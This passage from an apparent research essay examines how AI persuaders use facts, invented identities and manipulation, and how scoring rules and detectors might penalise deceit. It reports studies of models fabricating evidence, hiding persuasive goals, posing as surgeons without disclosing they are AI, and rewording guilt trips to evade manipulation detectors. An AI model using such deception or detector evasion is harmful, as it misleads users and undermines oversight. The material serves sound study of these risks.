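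*Just the Facts* (2026) found that when conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory, larger reductions were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

### What changes when the listener knows

Telling people they are talking to an AI has little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) describe an experiment they ran in the week before a European Union rule began to require such notices. Their chatbot argued for a policy with facts and evidence, and was instructed to hide its goal of persuading people. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no notice, a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content, or that label plus the chatbot's actual instructions.

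| What participants saw | Belief shift |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instruction to hide the goal | 6.3 points |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In all three groups, 98–99% said so afterward. Revealing the instructions gave them new information and halved the effect. People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The chatbot still persuaded them by 6 points, so it can change minds with facts even when it is openly partisan. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only this one tactic, and a different one might work better on people who are already wary.

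Labels also make little difference when people would otherwise be unsure who wrote a message. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written political messages attributed to an AI, to a human or to nobody. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. The messages moved readers by almost 10 points on average, and the difference between the human and AI labels was about one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

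Some evidence suggests that a machine has an advantage in live conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

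Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing another person's mind but assume an AI's position is fixed, so they don't bother to argue with it. Arguing would make them more attached to their own view, because they would have to think of reasons for it. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. The labeling experiment also used one-way messages, which would explain why it found no such advantage.

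Other results fit this pattern less well. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that an AI was about as persuasive when researchers described it as an expert, implying that it was human. The subject may matter, because a person defending a conspiracy theory against detailed evidence has less room to argue than a person who prefers evening exercise. In a University of Michigan study of 482 adults, described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, an AI that disagreed with people about dilemmas such as whether to forgive a cheating partner didn't significantly reduce their confidence. That study had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have dismissed anyone's disagreement on such a personal question.

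Tomaino's finding is an extra reason for an optimizer to favor facts when the audience knows the persuader is a machine. Listing claims works best when nobody interrupts to challenge them.

### Why the Reddit accounts argued differently

A persuader that people know is a machine can't credibly claim to have lost a brother. The easiest material for it to produce that listeners won't check is factual claims. An account that doesn't disclose that it is a machine can make those claims and also invent a biography. This difference could explain why chatbots were most persuasive with information in trials where participants knew they were talking to a machine, while about two-thirds of the Zurich comments appealed to invented experiences.

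This explanation is an inference. No published trial appears to have varied both whether listeners know they are talking to a machine and whether the machine may invent a human speaker. Such a trial would need four groups:

| | Model may invent a speaker | Model may not |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners don't know it is a machine | A | B |
| Listeners know it is a machine | C | D |

If A, B, C and D are the average belief shifts in the four groups, the explanation predicts that A − B is larger than C − D. Permission to invent a person should increase a machine's persuasiveness more when readers aren't told it is a machine than when they are. The labeling experiments don't test this because they changed only the label and kept the text the same, whereas an optimizer would rewrite the text to suit the label.

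A rival explanation is that forum comments are short. The AI in the 2026 trials made 37 claims over six or seven replies, or about six per 294-word reply. At that rate, a 226-word comment, the median length for the Zurich accounts, has room for only four or five. A writer who can't fit in many claims may be more persuasive with a story, whether or not readers know that a machine wrote it. The four-group trial could distinguish between the two explanations if every group received messages of the same length.

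In the 2026 trials, the researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was human or AI, and facts were still the most persuasive tactic. But the AI had instructions to provide information, so the trials didn't show whether posing as a nurse would have worked better. Many listeners probably guessed they were talking to an AI anyway, because a reply of almost 300 words arrived within a second.

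An AI that discloses it is an AI can still invent testimony from other people. It can quote a nurse who doesn't exist, as the courtroom prosecutor quoted made-up forensic experts, and a listener who never checks statistics is unlikely to check the quotation. The AI may not even need invented sources to be believed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) had an AI assistant argue against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario that participants knew nothing about. The results suggest that people were more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert.

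Finally, a company can easily turn an AI that discloses what it is into one that often fails to. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested whether language models would reveal that they were AI when users questioned them about their expertise. With no role, or in the role of an AI assistant, they did so in more than 99% of responses. When the researchers gave them professional roles, the rate fell to 36%. These roles already implied false credentials, so nobody had to ask the models to claim any. A model playing a neurosurgeon revealed that it was an AI in only 4% of first responses.

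### Four settings compared

Which tactic an optimizer would find depends mostly on three features of the setting: whether listeners can check who is speaking, whether they can check the facts, and whether the persuader later faces consequences for deceit. The first three answer columns below are judgments about typical cases, and the last column shows which predictions are supported by some test.

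| Setting | Can listeners check identity? | Can they check facts? | Does the persuader pay later for deceit? | Predicted tactic | Evidence for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum | Rarely | Yes, and other readers may do it for them | Very little, since a new account is free | Invented experience, supported by a few factual claims | Partly tested. The Zurich accounts used both and won deltas, but no group had to argue without inventing people |
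| Declared chatbot | They know it is a machine, but often not who instructs it or why | Yes, but few do so during a conversation | Little for a short campaign, more for a company with a name to protect | Many factual claims, some of them false | Tested by Hackenburg and colleagues and, with mixed results, by Lin and colleagues. Invented speakers untested |
| Human salesperson | Name and employer, but not private life | Mostly, often only after the purchase | Yes, through returns, complaints and lost customers | Favorable true facts, with small invented experiences and urgency | Prediction only |
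| Repeated dealings with one listener | Increasingly, as details accumulate | Increasingly, as results come in | Yes, if the listener finds out | Honesty about what the listener will discover, and flattery or invention about the rest | Prediction only |

A furniture salesperson can't easily pretend to be a surgeon, because the customer can see that the salesperson works for the store. A customer who finds that an oak table is really pine will return it. But the salesperson can safely invent a small personal experience, such as "I bought the same one for my mother," because the customer has no similar way to check it.

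None of the trials described here measured which tactics experienced salespeople would learn from an outcome-only score. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists experienced salespeople among the groups that might do better than the humans it tested. The closest evidence is from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 participants in which AI shopping assistants were highly effective at steering people toward sponsored products, and most people didn't notice. Unlike the assistants, a human salesperson usually has a stake in whether the customer comes back.

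With repeated dealings, a lie is worth telling only if

immediate gain > chance of discovery × value of the future influence it would destroy.

Suppose an adviser expects ten more conversations with the same client, and honest advice would move the client by 4 points in each. A lie would add 3 points today, but if the client discovered it, they would never listen again, and the adviser would lose the 40 points expected from those conversations. The lie raises the adviser's expected total only if the chance of discovery is below 3/40, or 7.5%. The client will discover a false delivery date when nothing arrives, but is very unlikely to discover an invented childhood. Repeated dealings should therefore discourage lies mainly when the client is likely to discover them.

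Even that protection works only if the optimizer counts the later conversations. If a company scores each conversation separately and keeps whatever worked, its calculation leaves out the 40 points.

There is some evidence that a machine's reputation affects how well it persuades. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, it persuaded people less if they perceived it as politically biased. A client who catches an adviser in a lie would presumably react at least as strongly. But researchers have mostly chosen the tactic in advance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser talked with the same person several times, under instructions to build rapport and with permission to lie. It always had to defend its assigned answers, so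 it couldn't learn that honesty worked better. To test the last row of the table, researchers would have to let a persuader adjust its tactics over months with the same listener, and let the listener find out which of its claims had been false.

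## Scores that make deceit costly

A client who catches an adviser lying can stop listening to them, but strangers who talk only once can't respond to a lie this way. A designer who wants honest persuasion therefore has to build a penalty for deceit into the score. There are several ways to do this, and each reduces the reward for some tactics but not others.

### Banning named tactics

The most direct change is to list forbidden tactics and subtract points for using them. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search their public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an outside group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive.

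Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to change beliefs less, and those with attacks on outsiders tended to change them more. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. If the effects are causal, an optimizer would lose little by dropping appeals to guilt, but optimization could favor disguised attacks on outsiders.

A list of banned tactics also misses any that nobody thought to include. This list omits invented identities and feigned sympathy, so a persuader could obey it while posing as a grieving brother.

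An absolute ban helps only to the extent that the checker catches violations. Suppose an honest reply scores 8, an undetected guilt trip scores 11, and a detected one scores zero. Guilt trips still score higher on average unless the checker catches more than about 27% of them. The penalty Wei and colleagues used in training likewise reduced misaligned tactics but did not eliminate them.

### Checking the facts

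Fact-checking removes invented studies and forged confessions. It doesn't catch personal stories that nobody can check, or paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as presenting literally true statements to mislead. For example, an opponent of a lower speed limit could report that collisions doubled on a nearby road after a similar change, without mentioning that they rose from one to two.

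In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how much less persuasive a language model becomes when it has to be accurate. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated it again. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in all but one experiment, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

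| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

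When these models could lie, they were about equally good at promoting theories and debunking them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to. Instructing it to be accurate made it about 60% less effective at promoting theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them.

Part of that loss came from conversations where the model had to promote a theory accurately but didn't promote it. This happened in 14.8% of cases, often because the model argued against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, even though few of its claims were false. Paltering seems to explain much of that remaining effect. Even in the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's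 conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points.

GPT-5.2 also had permission to invent evidence, but when the researchers told it to promote a theory, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three companies' models mostly complied.

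The average shifts don't show two advantages that debunking had over promoting the theory. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people who heard a debunking moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the theory promoted. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. Debunking cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promotion raised it by no more than 8.8 points with any model. A score based on what listeners would say in public might therefore favor honest persuasion more than one based on private ratings.

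The accuracy results are limited because Costello and colleagues put the requirement in a prompt, and nobody trained the model to get around it. A model trained on belief shift, with a penalty for false claims, would be rewarded for finding the true facts that most mislead people.

Models already slant true facts without such training. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. They asked the models to summarize the facts either neutrally or on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as signing people up. The models rarely left out the unfavorable facts, but they tended to put the favorable ones first and soften the rest, for instance by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". A checker could look for this by comparing each argument with a neutral summary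 of the same evidence, but someone would first have to decide which evidence to include.

### Rules about who is speaking

A ban on first-person claims about identity or personal experience rules out statements such as "I'm a nurse" or "My brother died." An honest language model loses nothing under this ban, since it has no personal life to report. Among human persuaders, the ban would also stop real nurses from mentioning their work, so verifying their identities would be better than banning such claims.

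A model can still imply a career without claiming one. "After enough night shifts, you stop trusting the official staffing figures" contains no "I", but most readers would picture someone who has worked on a ward. The model can also quote a nurse who doesn't exist.

Requiring a model to admit that it is an AI works better when the instruction is specific. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, some models described medical schools and surgical residencies they had never attended. Models playing a neurosurgeon acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of responses. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised that to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. A response counted as disclosure even if the model went on speaking as a surgeon, which suggests that a model could easily satisfy such a rule by admitting once that it is an AI and then resuming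 the persona.

Revealing a chatbot's goal and instructions reduces its persuasiveness far more than labeling it as AI does, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators borrow from the European Union's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors. They also argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise describe its purpose as "road safety" and leave out that it wants a no vote.

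### Measuring again after weeks

A second rating a few weeks later removes credit for agreement that people give only to end a guilt trip or meet a false deadline. It should also make false credentials less useful, since trusted sources lost their advantage within a month in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

The delay is less effective against false information that people remember. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the "continued influence effect", in which a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning even after a retraction. An optimizer might therefore replace guilt trips with memorable fabrications. It might also contact the listener again just before the second rating.

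Honest persuasion also fades. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor initially corrected misconceptions better than a textbook, but its lead had shrunk two months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, only 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect remained in the later ratings. Detecting the smaller effect with the same confidence would take about 46 times as many listeners, if ratings vary equally at both times. That makes delayed ratings useful for an occasional audit but impractical for training that needs feedback on thousands of attempts.

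### Measuring again after a debrief

A designer could instead tell listeners which tactics the persuader used and then ask what they believe. This should remove most of the gain from any tactic that depends on concealment, such as inventing an identity, while preserving the effect of an honest argument.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants talked with a model that promoted a theory. They then learned that it might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after the conversation and fell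 to 10% after the correction.

In the experiment with newer models, people who had heard a debunking also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking still had an effect afterward. Scoring persuasion after the corrective conversation would therefore have given promoters of conspiracy theories a negative score, while debunkers would have kept their credit.

These results are encouraging, but participants gave their final ratings immediately after the correction, so the false claims could have regained some influence later. The correction was also a form of persuasion, which may be why belief fell below its starting point. The correcting model also had the unusual advantage of reading the persuader's instructions. In most settings, a debriefer would have to recognize inventions from the text alone, and any it missed would keep their full score. An optimizer could also prepare listeners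 for the debrief, for example by warning them that "they'll tell you I made this up".

### Crediting only movement toward the truth

When a question has a known answer, the score can add points when people's beliefs move toward it and subtract points when they move away. This removes the reward for arguing a false side well. Nearly all of the theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments were false, so GPT-5.2 would have gained points by switching to arguing against them, and Claude would have lost points if it had agreed to argue for them.

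*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model as the listener. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions was 55.9% before persuasion. It rose to 93.5% after three turns of persuasion toward the right answers and fell to 27.3% after three turns of misleading persuasion. An outcome-only score would reward both persuaders. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) applies the same principle to listeners, training them to accept persuasion when it would correct them and resist it otherwise.

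Truth-based credit still rewards lying in support of a true conclusion. A prosecutor who forges a guilty defendant's confession would get as much credit as one who finds real evidence. A model trained this way could learn to invent witnesses, then keep doing so on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Many arguments on r/ChangeMyView are about questions of that kind. Whether a city should lower a speed limit depends partly on how many collisions this would prevent, which researchers can study, and partly on how to weigh safety against slower journeys. A designer could score the factual part separately, or wait to see whether collisions fall, but no later result will settle the trade-off. Treating expert or majority opinion as the answer would reward persuaders for pushing everyone toward the consensus, even where it is wrong. A rating after a debrief seems the best substitute, because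 it measures whether listeners still accept their change of view once they know how they were persuaded, and the designer doesn't have to know which side is right.

### When the detector becomes the target

Several of these changes need a detector, a person or program that recognizes manipulation. Its verdict is only a proxy for manipulation, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. If training penalizes a model for flagged replies, the model can get a higher score by manipulating less or by manipulating in ways the detector misses. For example, it might replace "If you vote no and another child dies, you'll have killed her" with "I'm sure you'd want to be able to look her parents in the eye." The new version contains no accusation or threat but applies much the same guilt.

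Williams and colleagues similarly found that filtering training conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Detectors can also respond to the wrong features. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that mostly tracked whether a statement was true but relied partly on irrelevant cues, so a hand-written example could fool it.

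A detector can reduce manipulation but lead developers to underestimate how much remains. Suppose that 100 drafts include 30 blatant guilt trips, 10 polite ones and 60 honest drafts, and that a detector flags 90% of the blatant guilt trips, 10% of the polite ones and none of the honest drafts. Removing the 28 flagged drafts leaves 72, of which 12 are manipulative. If a model then learns to write like the remaining drafts, about 17% of its drafts will be manipulative, down from 40%. But the detector will flag only 5% of the model's drafts, because three-quarters of its guilt trips will be polite. A developer who relied on the flags would think the problem was less than a third of its real size.

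The drop from 40% to 17% is still useful. An imperfect check can change which tactic takes the least effort, which may be enough to change most of what a persuader does. Inventing a statistic takes a person a few seconds, whereas finding a true one that misleads takes research, much as honest work does. In the budget model, raising the cost of deceit to c = 4 lifts the honest share of the persuader's time to 88%, with the rest going to deceit because a little of it is still worthwhile.

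This reply is weaker for language models, which can search through true facts very quickly, so a fact-check may hinder them less. The reply also depends on the detector staying useful as the optimizer adapts. Developers can help by keeping a second detector out of training and using it only for audits, but if they keep choosing whichever model passes, their selection optimizes against that detector too.

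### A contest to test the argument

The four-group trial of disclosure and permission to invent a speaker would test much more of the argument if the persuaders could learn from their scores. Human debaters and language models could each argue under all four combinations, so that differences in skill aren't mistaken for the effect of a persona. When identity is disclosed, listeners would see whether their partner was an AI and, if human, the person's verified occupation. People can't forget the tricks they learned in earlier conditions, so each person should go through the conditions in a random order. For the models, each condition could start with a fresh copy.

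The persuaders would compete over several rounds for a prize that depended only on immediate belief shift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a tournament that could serve as a starting point. In it, 1,154 laypeople held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. Those who took part shifted beliefs by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for laypeople who hadn't gone through the tournament. The new contest would also show persuaders their scores after each round and let them change their methods. Coders who didn't know the scores would count invented experiences, fabrications and emotional pressure.

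If the argument is right, invented identities should spread from round to round when persuaders may use them and listeners don't know who is speaking, and spread less when identity is disclosed. If persuaders tried invented identities and then dropped them, or if permission to use them didn't raise scores, the argument would be wrong about this tactic. In the groups without permission, researchers could see whether persuaders turned to emotional pressure or to better evidence instead.

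The listeners should be people, since Chen and colleagues found that models are poor substitutes for them. Messages should be equally long in every group, and some questions should have known answers. Listeners would rate their belief once immediately, once after a debrief and once a month later. Only the immediate rating would count toward the prize. Researchers could then calculate how each alternative score would have ranked the same persuaders.

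Testing the main prediction means comparing two differences, which takes many conversations. Judging from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's margins of error, individual results have a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 1,400 conversations in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. That is 5,600 in total, less than a third of the 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

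Unlike the Reddit users, participants would have to consent. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and this contest would also have to warn people that their partner might be a machine or might invent a life story. The warning would make listeners more suspicious than forum users usually are, so the contest would probably underestimate how well invented identities work on a forum.
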